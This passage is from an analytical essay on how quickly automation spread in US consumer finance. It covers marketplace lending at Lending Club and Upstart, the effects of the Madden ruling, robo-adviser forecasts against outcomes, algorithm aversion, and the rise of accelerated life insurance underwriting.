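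In 2017 the worldwide forecast would have looked too cautious, because the Cambridge total that year was above $400 billion, most of it from China. Many Chinese platforms were frauds or close to insolvency, and the authorities shut the industry down. By late 2020 they said that no peer-to-peer platforms were left. Regulation clearly ended that market, but the authorities were responding to lost savings, so their action is little evidence of whether software can choose borrowers.

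Moldow's $1 trillion forecast is harder to score because he never said exactly which companies counted. The platforms' lending would have had to grow almost ninefold in five years, from $114 billion in 2020. Dixit expected US digital lenders to grow by 26% a year to 2024. At that rate, the worldwide total would have been about $360 billion in 2025. Upstart, a large American platform, originated about $2.9 billion in loans in the third quarter of 2025 (Upstart, 2025). It would take more than 80 companies of that size to lend $1 trillion a year.

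Moldow's forecast did much better under a looser definition. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements and their co-authors estimated that online platforms and big technology companies together lent about $800 billion in 2019. Most of this came from Chinese technology companies such as Ant Group, which got most of the money it lent from banks. Moldow did expect banks to fund loans on marketplaces, so Ant's loans arguably count, but Ant was not the kind of company his firm had invested in. Whether the forecast was roughly right or badly wrong depends on how one classifies Ant, so it is not much use.

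The American platforms did become large in one narrow market, instalment lending. PaymentsJournal reports that marketplace lenders' share of US instalment lending overtook the banks' in 2017. Rivera had put the sector at 1.1% of unsecured loans in January 2016. Both can be true if Rivera's figure includes credit card debt, which is many times larger than instalment lending.

### Lending Club becomes a bank

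Moldow thought marketplaces would have lower costs than banks. Lending Club expected its operating expenses in 2015 to equal 2.7% of outstanding loans, against 6.95% at a typical bank, and about half of the difference came from having no branches. But this comparison left out the cost of the money being lent. Bank depositors accept low interest because the government insures their savings, while investors in unsecured loans want much higher returns.

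Institutional investors can also leave. Moldow warned that their money "departs as quickly as it arrives" when loans perform badly or the economy turns. Institutions already owned most of Lending Club's and Prosper's loans in 2014. In May 2016 Lending Club's founder, Renaud Laplanche, resigned after an internal review found that staff had changed the dates on some loans sold to an investor. Several large buyers paused their purchases, and originations fell from about $2.75 billion in the first quarter to less than $2 billion in the second. Investors distrusted the company's management, but nothing suggests that borrowers had turned against its software.

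In February 2020 Lending Club agreed to buy Radius Bank, a small online bank in Boston, for $185 million. The pandemic struck within weeks. Dixit reports that many loan investors withdrew and that Lending Club tightened its lending standards. At the end of September it was still keeping throughput 40% to 50% below normal. At the end of 2020 it closed its notes programme, through which individuals had funded slices of loans, and in February 2021 it completed the bank purchase.

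Lending Club could now fund loans with deposits and keep more of the loans itself. Moldow had argued against this, saying that a company lending from its own balance sheet can continue only while it can borrow cheaply. He was right about the danger, but marketplaces turned out to need cheap money too. Lending Club gave up much of the marketplace funding model but kept using statistical models to choose borrowers.

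### Upstart and the share of loans with no human step

Upstart kept the two inventions more separate from the beginning. It supplies a machine-learning model to banks and credit unions, which make the loans and keep them or sell them to investors. The model uses education and employment as well as credit history.

In the third quarter of 2025, 91% of the loans made through Upstart needed no human intervention from the company, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*. This is a far higher rate of unassisted decisions than the mortgage figures support, but it covers only completed loans. Upstart reported 428,056 loans that quarter and a conversion rate (loans as a share of people who asked for a rate) of 20.6%. That implies about 2.1 million people asked, of whom roughly 390,000, or 19%, got a fully automated loan. The rest include applicants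 whom Upstart turned down, people who disliked the rate and people who never finished. Because the 91% figure excludes refusals, it doesn't show how many of them involved a person.

Upstart's lending has since grown. It originated a record 558,000 loans, worth $4.2 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Loan Originations Jump 50% as It Preps Bank Launch* (2026). Ehsan's *Upstart's CEO Keeps Buying the Stock, and Now Its Co-Founder Is Too* (2026) puts third-quarter originations at $4.12 billion, up 44% from a year earlier.

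Upstart is becoming a bank too. PYMNTS's *Upstart Receives Conditional OCC Approval for Bank Charter* (2026) reported that the company received conditional approval in July 2026 from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. But its plan differs from Lending Club's. According to Pape's *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* (2026), the new bank will replace Upstart's partner banks as the "primary originator" of its loans, while outside buyers keep their role. Upstart will therefore still depend on investors, but no longer on other companies' licences.

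### What US law asks of a credit model

US federal law does not generally require a person to review a refusal of credit, which is one reason the automated share could go so high. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the result. A lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and it cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

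Giving reasons for a refusal is easy with a scorecard, because the lender can see where the applicant lost points. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of inputs, and the effect of one can depend on the others. Lenders therefore compare the applicant with a reference applicant and divide the difference in predicted risk among the inputs. Suppose the model predicts a 6% chance of default for the reference applicant and 14% for someone the lender refuses. The method might add four percentage points for high debts, three for a recent missed payment and two for a short time in the job, and subtract one for savings. The lender would then cite the debts and the missed payment. Using a different reference applicant could change the order of the inputs, so the reasons depend partly on the method. The duty to give reasons adds work and rules out models that a lender cannot explain at all,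 but it has not stopped lenders from using machine learning.

Discrimination claims are less predictable. A lender may not treat applicants differently because of race, sex or other protected characteristics. Under disparate impact doctrine, a neutral-looking rule can also be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes one group. The lender can defend the rule by showing a business need, but loses if an alternative would meet that need with less harm. Machine learning makes such alternatives easier to find, because a lender can train and compare thousands of versions of a model. It is unclear how much accuracy a lender must give up for a fairer version. Upstart and an outside monitor, appointed under an agreement with two advocacy groups, ended their work in 2024 without agreeing on that point.

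The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer credit, tried to reduce the uncertainty. In September 2017 it sent Upstart its first no-action letter, in which CFPB staff said they did not intend to recommend enforcement over the model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In return, Upstart had to share data on its lending. In 2019 the CFPB published results from Upstart's own comparison of its machine-learning model with a traditional one. The machine-learning model approved 27% more applicants, at average interest rates 16% lower.

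Upstart received a second no-action letter in 2020, meant to last three years, but asked the CFPB to end it in June 2022 so that it could add variables to its model without waiting for the regulator to review them. Upstart gave up legal protection to update its model sooner, so it probably did not regard fair-lending law as its main obstacle.

Federal policy has since moved away from disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, and in November the CFPB proposed to stop recognising them under Regulation B. Neither step changed the duty to explain a refusal or the ban on intentional discrimination. States can still enforce their own laws, and in July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over claims that its automated underwriting risked unfair harm to Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.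 A national lender in late 2026 therefore still had reason to test its models for disparate impact.

### The Madden ruling

The best evidence on legal uncertainty comes from *Madden v. Midland Funding*, a case about an old credit card debt. Federal law lets a bank charge customers in any state the interest rates its home state allows. Lending marketplaces used this rule by having a partner bank, often in Utah, make each loan and sell it a few days later. In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled in *Madden* that a debt buyer that was not a bank could not rely on the original bank's exemption from New York's interest limits. Structured Credit Investor described the ruling as the main source of regulatory scrutiny for marketplace lending.

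The ruling was binding only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, which created a natural experiment. The same companies used the same software in the same national economy, but the law had suddenly become doubtful in those three states. In *How Does Legal Enforceability Affect Consumer Lending?* (2017), Colleen Honigsberg, Robert Jackson and Richard Squire used data from three marketplace platforms to compare lending before and after the ruling in the affected states and elsewhere.

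Credit grew more slowly in Connecticut and New York, and loans there became smaller. The riskiest borrowers, who pay the highest rates, were affected most. Loans to people with FICO scores below 625 fell by about half in the two states while more than doubling elsewhere. If these loans had followed the trend in other states, there would have been over four times as many.

Honigsberg and her colleagues found no sign that borrowers stopped paying to exploit the ruling. Lenders pulled back because a court might void their loans. In New York, a borrower may owe nothing on a loan whose interest rate exceeds the legal limit. If an investor expects to earn $500 on a $10,000 loan after defaults, a 5% chance that a court will void the loan cancels that gain.

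This is strong evidence that legal doubt can cut lending quickly with no change in the software, but weaker evidence about the national shortfall. Connecticut and New York hold about 7% of the US population, and borrowers with credit scores below 625 were never the core of the business. The average score at Lending Club was 708 in 2019, according to Dixit. Investors elsewhere may have worried that other courts would follow, and a comparison between states would miss that effect. In mid-2020 federal bank regulators issued rules stating that a lawful interest rate stays lawful after a bank sells the loan. The pandemic had disrupted lending by then, so national volumes cannot show how much the rules helped.

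### Legal doubt and the price of money

Regulation also restricted funding directly. Moldow notes that Prosper and Lending Club both had to stop operating for a time in 2008 to satisfy the SEC, and that Lending Club could still accept investors' money in only 26 states in 2014. Those limits probably hurt the original model, in which individuals lent to each other, but they mattered less once institutions supplied most of the money.

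The swings in funding were much larger. Originations at the US digital lenders that Dixit followed fell 72% from the first to the second quarter of 2020, then rose 83% in the third, to about half their first-quarter level. Investors came back largely because the Federal Reserve had supported credit markets. Demand also fell, because households were spending less and small businesses could get cheap government-backed loans.

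Upstart's next collapse is a cleaner test because it happened without a lockdown. Its partners made about $4.5 billion of loans in the first quarter of 2022 and $1.0 billion in the first quarter of 2023, a fall of 78%. Over the same period, the Federal Reserve raised the top of its target interest rate from 0.25% to 5%. Investors could earn a decent return on government bonds, and borrowers faced higher rates on new loans. Moldow had dismissed critics who thought marketplace lending needed low rates, writing that it "works in all interest rate environments".

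Interest rates do not fully explain changes in Upstart's lending. Its quarterly lending was again close to its 2022 level in late 2026, when Ehsan puts the top of the Federal Reserve's range at 4%. New products, better models and new agreements with loan buyers may have helped. The software has also caused problems. Upstart's shares fell in 2025 after its model reacted too strongly to economic signals, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). Daily lending fell 9% between September and October 2026, and Upstart cut its revenue forecast for the year. Its chief executive, Paul Gu, blamed the economy, according to FinancialContent's *Upstart (NASDAQ:UPST) posts better-than-expected sales in Q3 2026, stock soars* (2026). Gu has an incentive to blame the economy rather than his product, but the earlier record makes his explanation believable.

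While Upstart's lending was collapsing, the share of its loans that were fully automated rose from about 74% in the first quarter of 2022 to 84% a year later. Investors had become much less willing to fund the loans, but Upstart did not go back to having people decide who should get them.

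## Robo-advice

A robo-adviser, an online service that uses software to invest its customers' savings, has to persuade people to hand over their money. In 2015 the consulting firm A.T. Kearney forecast that robo-advisers would manage $2.2 trillion in the United States by 2020. The forecast was nearly three times too high by one count of the market and at least 18 times too high by another. The counts differ mainly because researchers disagreed about whether a service with human advisers is still a robo-adviser.

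### From questionnaire to portfolio

A new customer answers questions about their age, goals and finances, when they will need the money, and how they would react to a loss. The software uses the answers to choose one of several ready-made portfolios, usually of exchange-traded funds (ETFs). ETFs can be bought and sold like shares, and most track a market index. A young saver might get 90% stocks and 10% bonds, while someone near retirement might get 40% stocks and 60% bonds.

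As prices change, the portfolio drifts away from its target split between stocks and bonds. Suppose a customer invests $10,000, with 60% in stocks and 40% in bonds, and stocks then rise by 30% while bonds stay flat. Stocks now make up 66% of an $11,800 portfolio. Many services rebalance when the drift passes a set limit, such as five percentage points, so the software would sell $720 of stocks and buy bonds with the money.

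Morningstar's *2025 Robo-Advisor Report* (2025) put the median fee at 0.25% of assets a year, compared with about 1% for a traditional adviser. On $15,000, that is $37.50 a year instead of about $150.

The calculations are simple, and the first robo-advisers could already do them when they opened to the public around 2010. Some of the extra features were less reliable. Many services offer tax-loss harvesting, which means selling a fund that has fallen in price, using the loss to reduce the customer's taxes, and buying a similar fund. The research firm Backend Benchmarking opened real accounts to see what happened during the market crash of early 2020. Its *2020Q2 Robo Report Robo Ranking* (2020) found that TD Ameritrade's software had turned over 127% of the portfolio in six months, while SigFig and Citizens Bank had made no such trades, although all three advertised tax-loss harvesting.

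Managing a portfolio is also only part of a financial adviser's job. Morningstar argues that human advisers now add the most value on insurance, estate planning, taxes and pay in company stock. In early 2025, most robo-advisers still did not help customers work out how much to withdraw in retirement. Measuring the adoption lag from about 2010 is therefore fair for portfolio management, but not for financial advice as a whole.

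### The forecasts for 2020

Kearney estimated that robo-advisers held 0.5% of US investable assets in 2015, and expected the share to reach 2.7% by 2018 and 5.6% by 2020, according to Euromoney's *Fintech*. KPMG's *Robo advising* (2016) shows the year-by-year path, with half of the 2020 money coming from existing investments and half from savings not yet invested.

Cerulli Associates, a research firm, expected robo-advice assets to grow from $18.7 billion to $489 billion. Its forecast included both start-ups and large firms such as Charles Schwab and Vanguard, and allowed for human involvement, according to InvestmentNews' *2,500% asset growth projected for robo-advice platforms* (2015). BI Intelligence, the research arm of Business Insider, forecast that robo-advisers would manage about 10% of the world's professionally managed assets, or around $8 trillion, according to Business Insider's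 *THE ROBO-ADVISING REPORT*. The same round 10% had appeared in forecasts for marketplace lending. Another research firm, MyPrivateBanking, expected only $255 billion worldwide.

Backend Benchmarking, which counts the market broadly, put assets at $631 billion at the end of 2019: $247 billion with established financial firms, $50 billion with independent robo-advisers and $334 billion with services that advise people on their workplace retirement plans. Its *The Robo Report* (2021) reported growth of about 25% in a year, which implies about $790 billion at the end of 2020. Without the workplace services, the 2019 total was $297 billion, and the same growth rate would bring it to about $370 billion. That is plausible, since the five largest retail services alone held about $320 billion at the end of 2020, according to the figures in InvestmentNews' *Top 5 largest robo-advisers by AUM* (2021).

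The consulting firm Opimas used a much narrower definition. In *Roboadvisors*, it left out every service that gives customers access to a human adviser, including those of Vanguard and Schwab, and arrived at a total of $120 billion worldwide at the end of 2020.

The last three columns of this table give each forecast divided by the outcome, so a figure above 1 means the forecast was too high.

| Forecaster | Area | Forecast for 2020 | All US services ($790 billion) | US, without workplace plans ($370 billion) | Worldwide, no human advisers ($120 billion) |
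|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BI Intelligence | World | $8 trillion | 10 | 22 | 67 |
| A.T. Kearney | US | $2.2 trillion | 2.8 | 5.9 | 18 |
| Cerulli | US | $489 billion | 0.6 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| MyPrivateBanking | World | $255 billion | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

Some of these comparisons mix US and worldwide figures. Opimas's total is worldwide, so Kearney and Cerulli, who forecast only the US, missed by more than the last column suggests. Comparing BI Intelligence's worldwide forecast with US assets makes it look somewhat worse than it was, but it was wrong under any definition.

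Cerulli's forecast was 38% too low on the broad count and about 30% too high if workplace services are excluded. The second comparison is probably fairer, because Cerulli's report was about firms that sell directly to consumers. A 30% error is good for a forecast of 26-fold growth. Under Opimas's definition, however, the forecast was too high by a factor of four.

The treatment of Vanguard affects the totals most. Its main service, Personal Advisor Services, is a hybrid in which software does the core work and customers can also reach a human professional. It held $212 billion at the end of 2020, more than Opimas's total for the world. Changes in coverage can also look like growth. About a fifth of Backend Benchmarking's 2019 total came from two workplace services it had not counted the year before.

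### What Kearney got wrong

Kearney based its optimism on a comparison with ETFs, which had grown from 0.2% of US investable assets in 1999 to 4.9% in 2013. It expected robo-advice to spread much faster because information now travelled more quickly. At the ETF pace, about 26% a year, robo-advice would have grown from Kearney's starting share of 0.5% to 1.6% in 2020. On the broad count, robo-advice actually accounted for about 2% of the $39 trillion that Kearney's forecast implies, so the ETF growth rate would have given a better forecast than the faster rate Kearney chose.

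The match looks a little better than it is, because nobody knew the size of the market in 2015 very well. Kearney's 0.5% is roughly $170 billion. KPMG quotes another research firm, Aite, as expecting $55 billion to $60 billion by the end of that year, and Cerulli's starting figure was lower still. Part of Kearney's error may have been in its estimate of the market's size in 2015.

Assets are an awkward measure of adoption because they grow when markets rise, even if no new customers join. Assets at the five largest services grew 38% in 2019, but the S&P 500 index of large US companies returned over 30% that year. Counts of users also disagree. *Robos Continue to Grow, Particularly Among Millennials With Assets* cites research that about 8% of US households had money with a robo-adviser in 2020, which would be roughly 10 million. eMarketer's *The SEC will call for more transparency from robo-advisors*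 (2021) put the number of adult users in 2021 at 3.5 million.

Surveys of interest did not predict the shortfall. KPMG described a robo-adviser to 1,500 bank customers, and more than 75% said they were very or somewhat likely to consider one from their own bank. KPMG used the results to advise banks to enter the market. Even the 22% who answered "very likely" far exceeded the share of people who later signed up with any robo-adviser.

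The pandemic does not explain the slow adoption of robo-advice either. Digital lending collapsed in the spring of 2020, but robo-advisers gained customers. InvestmentNews (2020) reported that sign-ups at Wealthfront, a start-up, had risen by 68% since the market sell-off began, and that new accounts at TD Ameritrade's automated service were up 150% on a year earlier.

### Why firms with existing customers won

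Low fees were the start-ups' main selling point, but they made it hard to pay for finding customers. Opimas estimated that services without human advisers had seven million users in 2020 and just under $300 million in revenue, or about $43 per user. At that rate, a company that spent a hypothetical $300 on advertising to win a customer would need seven years of fees to recover the money, before paying for staff or software. Opimas blamed high acquisition costs and low profits for the closure of some services, and found that only a handful had become profitable.

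Vanguard's hybrid service had much better economics. *Algorithm Aversion*, a study of that service by Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023), covers about 55,000 clients who had previously managed their own investments. On average, they were 64 and had held Vanguard accounts for more than 13 years, so Vanguard didn't have to find them elsewhere. The median client had $479,000 in the service and, at Vanguard's 0.30% fee, paid about $1,440 a year, more than 30 times what Opimas's average user paid.

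Some of Vanguard's early growth in robo-advice came from clients it already advised. KPMG cites a report by the trade site RIABiz that nearly half of the assets in Personal Advisor Services in mid-2015 had come from an older Vanguard advice service that charged 0.70%. Vanguard itself had moved those clients to the new service, which charged less. The move added billions of dollars to the robo-advice industry's assets.

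Established firms were also better known. About half of the people in KPMG's survey had heard of the Schwab and Vanguard services, while only 8% to 15% had heard of start-ups such as Betterment and Wealthfront. A large firm can also afford to lose money on a robo-adviser. Schapiro, of the investment firm Condor Capital, points out in Financial Advisor's *RIA Uncovers the Hidden Diversity Among Roboadvisors* that Vanguard or Schwab can use one to move customers from accounts the customers run themselves into managed accounts, which bring in more revenue and are kept for longer.

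The forecasters predicted much of this. Cerulli expected large firms to drive growth, and BI Intelligence said those firms would not lose out to start-ups. But the venture capitalist Rebecca Lynn, who had invested in the start-up FutureAdvisor, told Euromoney that banks would struggle because consumers disliked them. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, bought FutureAdvisor in 2015 and sold FutureAdvisor's consumer business in 2023.

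But existing customers alone were not enough. J.P. Morgan shut its robo-adviser in December 2023. A spokesperson quoted by The Wealth Advisor said the business had not grown large enough or become profitable for many firms, including the bank. In April 2024 Goldman Sachs sold its Marcus Invest accounts to Betterment as part of a wider retreat from ordinary consumers. Morgan Stanley phased out its robo-adviser after buying E-Trade, which had a better-known one. The insurer Northwestern Mutual bought the start-up LearnVest in 2015 and closed it three years later.

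Meanwhile, the surviving start-ups became more like Vanguard. Betterment charged at most 0.35% a decade ago and now sells a premium service, with access to human planners, for 0.65%. Among the 16 large services that Morningstar assessed in 2025, Wealthfront was one of the few that offered no human advice.

### The market in 2025 and 2026

Morningstar estimated robo-advisers' US assets in 2024 at between $634 billion and $754 billion. That is about 2% of the $36.8 trillion held by investors with $100,000 to $5 million, and still less than Kearney had expected for 2018. Condor Capital, which now publishes the Robo Report, had already counted over $1 trillion, but its total includes workplace services. By its count, Vanguard was the largest provider at the end of 2023, with $312 billion, while Fidelity had $114 billion and Schwab had $81 billion.

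The independent robo-advisers are no longer small. By 2026 Betterment reported about $69.5 billion in some 1.3 million accounts. It managed $18.1 billion at the end of 2020, but that figure excludes its high-interest cash accounts, so the two are not strictly comparable.

This growth has not visibly come at the expense of human advisers. Connect Money's *Investment Advisor Industry Reached New Heights in 2025* (2026) reports that SEC-registered investment advisers had record numbers of firms, employees and clients in 2025. The figures cover firms of every kind, which managed $176.8 trillion, much of it for funds and institutions, so they are weak evidence about advisers who serve households. But Kearney had predicted that robo-advisers would take between $8 billion and $90 billion of traditional advisers' annual revenue by 2020, and if the industry had lost an amount near the top of that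 range, it would probably not employ a record number of people.

Human advisers have instead outsourced part of their own job. A model portfolio is a ready-made mix of funds that an adviser takes from an outside company and uses for many clients. According to Morningstar's *2026 US Model Portfolio Landscape*, such portfolios held $934 billion in March 2026, up 46% in a year and more than triple the total in June 2021. They vary in how much they rely on software, but they relieve the adviser of choosing investments, the task that robo-advisers automated. The client still pays and talks to a person. Kearney's forecast covered only money that customers gave to a robo-adviser, so it would have missed this shift even if its total had been right.

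### How far customers distrust the software

Many people in the industry think customers want a person to talk to. Aron Levine, who runs preferred banking at Bank of America, told The Wealth Advisor that clients "almost always" do, and that the bank's hybrid service was growing faster than its digital one. He may have a commercial interest in saying so, since he sells both services and the hybrid costs more.

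Psychologists have studied a stronger version of this claim, called algorithm aversion, which is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does better than a person. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes in its forecasts often chose to rely on a human instead, even when they had also seen the human do worse. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their volunteers gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm, although the effect was weaker among people with professional forecasting experience.

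The findings of algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion are fairly easy to reconcile, because the people who showed appreciation had mostly not seen the algorithm fail, while aversion appeared after errors. If investors behave similarly, they should be willing to try a robo-adviser but be tempted to leave when markets fall and it loses money, as even a well-run service eventually will.

Greig and her colleagues tested this outside the laboratory, using Vanguard's records from January 2014 to March 2018. Vanguard's software drew up each client's financial plan and portfolio. A human adviser then explained the plan, completed the sign-up and helped with matters such as estate planning. The advisers had virtually no effect on the portfolios. Vanguard matched clients with advisers based on who was free for the first call and how many clients each adviser already had, so the matching was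 close to random.

For each client, the researchers looked at how many of the adviser's other clients had stayed with the service, and sorted the advisers into high-retention and low-retention halves. Counting the client in question would have automatically made the adviser look better if that client stayed. The two groups of clients were very similar at the start, apart from small differences in age, sex and time with Vanguard.

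After three years, 90.6% of clients with high-retention advisers were still in the service, compared with 86.8% of those with low-retention advisers. After months when the market rose, clients of high-retention advisers quit at a rate of 3.4% a year, about 23% lower than the 4.4% rate for the other group. After months when the market fell, the monthly quit rate rose from 0.37% to 0.51% among clients of low-retention advisers and hardly changed among the rest.

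The researchers then used a model to ask why the adviser mattered. In its simplest version, a client quits after the first period if

φ − w·m − (1 − w)·y + ξ ≥ 0

Here φ is the client's continuing cost of using an automated service, including any discomfort. The client first expects the service to add a return of m, then sees a return of y. The weight w is how much the client still relies on the first expectation, and ξ covers everything else. A good adviser could lower φ, raise m, or make the client surer of m, which raises w and makes a bad month less alarming. An adviser cannot change the returns the software can earn.

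As clients gain experience, they learn from results and w falls towards zero, so their first expectation stops mattering. Yet high-retention advisers still cut the quit rate among experienced clients by about 21%, from 5.0% to 3.9% a year. This advantage should have faded if good advisers only corrected initial pessimism. Greig and her colleagues conclude that most of the effect in normal markets comes from φ, a lasting dislike of dealing with an algorithm, which a good adviser relieves.

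That conclusion goes further than the data. Every client in the study had a human adviser, so the study compares clients with better and worse advisers, not clients with and without one. Good advisers may also keep clients by helping with wills and taxes, which would reduce quitting even if nobody minded the algorithm. An earlier survey by Rossi and Utkus, two of the study's co-authors, found that people hire financial advisers largely for reasons other than maximising their returns. Greig works for Vanguard, which sells the human help, but the near-random matching makes the basic result hard to dismiss.

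The effect is also small compared with the forecasting errors. Among people who had already chosen the service, better advisers kept about one extra client in a hundred each year. The study cannot show how many others stayed away because they distrusted software, which would matter most for the adoption ceiling. The finding that a human adviser steadies clients when markets fall is better supported.

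### Whether regulation slowed robo-advice

US law let robo-advisers operate from the start. They register with the SEC and follow the same securities laws as human advisers, according to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers. The fiduciary duty falls on the registered firm, and no general rule requires a person to approve each portfolio. The country already had some 200 robo-advisers when the three largest start-ups still managed only about $4 billion to $6 billion each. Kearney and Cerulli both told reporters that established firms could enter the market easily.

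In February 2017, the SEC's staff published guidance on how robo-advisers could meet their existing duties. The staff asked firms to explain clearly how their software worked and what its limits were, to collect enough information through their questionnaires to give suitable advice, and to have compliance programmes that covered the software. The guidance did not add a licence or a test that the software had to pass.

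Enforcement has mostly concerned what firms told their customers. In December 2018 the SEC fined Wealthfront $250,000 over false statements about its tax-loss harvesting, and in 2023 Betterment paid $9 million over misstatements about its own. In March 2026, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Robo-Advisors*, Ally Invest agreed to pay $500,000 after the SEC found conflicts of interest in its "Cash-Enhanced" accounts, which charge no advisory fee but keep 30% of the customer's money in cash.

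The largest case was also about cash. Schwab Intelligent Portfolios charges no advisory fee and keeps between 6% and 30% of each portfolio in cash at Schwab's own bank, which earns money by lending it out. According to Morningstar's *The Best Robo-Advisors of 2025* (2025), Schwab paid $187 million in 2022 to settle SEC charges over the practice. Backend Benchmarking had estimated that customers earned $531 million less over six years than they would have if Schwab had charged an open 0.30% fee and invested the cash in bonds. It also estimated that Schwab made only about $185 million from the cash, compared with the $554 million the fee would have brought in. The estimates assume that every customer held about 10% in cash, as Backend Benchmarking's test account did.

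If those figures are roughly right, the settlement took everything Schwab had earned from the cash by mid-2021. Schwab kept the service open, and its robo assets rose from $57.9 billion at the end of 2020 to $81 billion at the end of 2023, partly because stock prices rose. Customers had reason to distrust Schwab, too, but there is no sign that many left.

The *Madden* ruling provided a clean test of regulation's effect on lending, but no similar rule change shows whether regulation held robo-advice back. Still, the firms that closed their services blamed weak demand, small scale and poor profits. Hybrid services, which include human advisers, had the same fiduciary duty as services without them, so that duty does not explain why the hybrids pulled ahead.

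Retirement savings are a possible exception. People who leave a job often move their savings from the employer's plan into a personal account, and an adviser who recommends this can have a conflict of interest, because the adviser then earns fees on the money. A Labor Department exemption lets advisers be paid for this advice if they meet certain conditions. In *Is a New Era Coming for Robo Advice* (2021), Groom Law Group, an employee benefits law firm, hoped that the department would extend the exemption to digital recommendations. A company with human advisers could use it when a person gave the advice, which may have helped the hybrids win older customers with large balances. Nobody seems to have measured how much money this diverted, and Vanguard already had an advantage with those customers for other reasons.

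## Automated underwriting of life insurance

A life insurer may not find out for 20 years that it accepted the wrong customer, whereas a robo-adviser's customers can check their balance every day and leave after a bad month. American insurers have sold ordinary policies without blood tests or medical exams since about 2012, but in 2024 they still let software decide only about a tenth of applications without a human underwriter.

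### What a life underwriter decides

A life underwriter estimates how likely an applicant is to die while the policy lasts, then decides whether to insure them and at what price. Insurers sort accepted applicants into risk classes. Healthy non-smokers usually go into a "preferred" class and pay the least, while people with serious conditions pay a surcharge or are turned down.

Life insurance underwriters traditionally relied on a medical exam, blood and urine samples, and often a statement from the applicant's doctor. *Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey* (Klein and Rudolph, 2019) reports that the process took four to six weeks at many companies. *An End To Paramed Exams In The Future?* (Koco, 2014) reports that the research firm Aite estimated the cost at $100 for a doctor's statement and $55 each for the exam and the lab work. A driving record, a prescription history and a report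 from MIB, which holds information from people's earlier insurance applications, cost $17 altogether.

Insurers already offered simplified issue, in which they ask a few health questions and skip the tests for everyone. According to Koco, it cost customers 30% to 40% more. In accelerated underwriting, insurers skip the tests only for applicants whose records suggest good health, and generally charge them the ordinary price. The rest go through the traditional process.

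### One application from start to finish

Suppose a 35-year-old applies online for a $500,000, 20-year life insurance policy. The software first checks whether the product, the amount and the applicant's age qualify for accelerated underwriting. *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report* (Klein and Li, 2023) found that the most common limits among 24 insurers were ages 18 to 60 and amounts from $100,000 to $1 million, so this applicant would usually qualify.

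The applicant answers questions about health, family history and smoking, and lets the insurer collect records. The software retrieves the applicant's prescription history, driving record and earlier insurance applications almost immediately. Some insurers also buy credit data, medical claims or electronic health records. Insurers use the records partly to check the answers. For example, someone who reports no illness but regularly fills insulin prescriptions probably has diabetes.

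A set of rules, sometimes combined with a predictive model, then sorts the application. If the records look clean, the software may approve the policy by itself (an unassisted decision) or pass the file to an underwriter, who decides without lab results. If something looks wrong, the applicant has to take the lab tests. In Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025), which covers 30 US insurers, the median time to a decision was seven days on the accelerated route and 22 on the traditional one.

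Insurers check the results in two ways. In a random holdout, the insurer tests a random sample of the applicants who could have skipped the tests. The lab might find cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, in someone who claimed not to smoke. In a post-issue audit, the insurer requests medical records after the policy starts. Munich Re's *Accelerated Underwriting* notes that the insurer may cancel the policy if the audit uncovers a material misrepresentation. Klein and Li found that insurers held out an average of 4% of cases in 2022 and audited 6%.

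### Forecasts of the end of the medical exam

Maria Thomson, an actuary, predicted in the Society of Actuaries' *Visions for the Future of the Life Insurance Sector* (2009) that by 2020 many insurers serving middle-income customers would use only electronic tools to place most of their policies. Tuohy (2013), in *New Study Digs Into Simplified Issue Policy Details*, reported that unnamed industry experts thought simplified issue would be the only form of life underwriting within ten years.

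Hank George, an underwriter with 45 years in the business, was more cautious. In *Life Underwriting in 2020*, George (2015) expected fewer exams and lab tests and "essentially universal" use of prescription records, but warned against a naive rush into "big data".

In 2017 Elliott Wallace of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, an analytics company that serves insurers, said that within ten years most people would no longer need a medical exam to buy life insurance, according to ProgramBusiness' *Applicants' Medical Exams to Go the Way of the Edsel*. *Insurance 2030*, from the consulting firm McKinsey, forecasts that "underwriting as we know it today ceases to exist" by 2030 for most personal and small-business products, with software handling most of the underwriting in seconds. That forecast was circulating by February 2019, when Risk & Insurance's *What Insurance Will Look Like in 2030* described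 it.

### What insurers reported by 2024

*Accelerated Underwriting* (Seeman and Herzog, 2024) says that life insurers increasingly regard accelerated programmes as the norm. The share of applications eligible for these programmes rose from 42% in Gen Re's 2021 survey to 59% in its 2025 survey, which covers applications made in 2024.

Eligibility only means that the applicant's age, the product and the amount fit the rules. Klein and Li also put the share of applicants who were eligible at 59% in 2022, and the insurers they surveyed expected to waive the tests for 46% of eligible cases. Multiplying the two averages suggests that about 27% of all applicants skipped the tests. Koco reports that Principal, an early adopter, waived exams for at least half of its target group of healthy applicants in 2014. The growth since then seems to have come mainly from letting more people try the accelerated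 route.

In two industry surveys, most applications went to a human underwriter. Gen Re's latest survey found that 12% of applications qualified for a fully automated route, 47% for an accelerated route with an underwriter, and 41% went through traditional underwriting. Munich Re's *2024 AUW Survey Results*, which covers 27 insurers that all had accelerated programmes, reports that an average of 11% were accelerated without human review. Both surveys exclude simplified issue, where decisions are automatic, so the automated share across all life insurance is probably higher.

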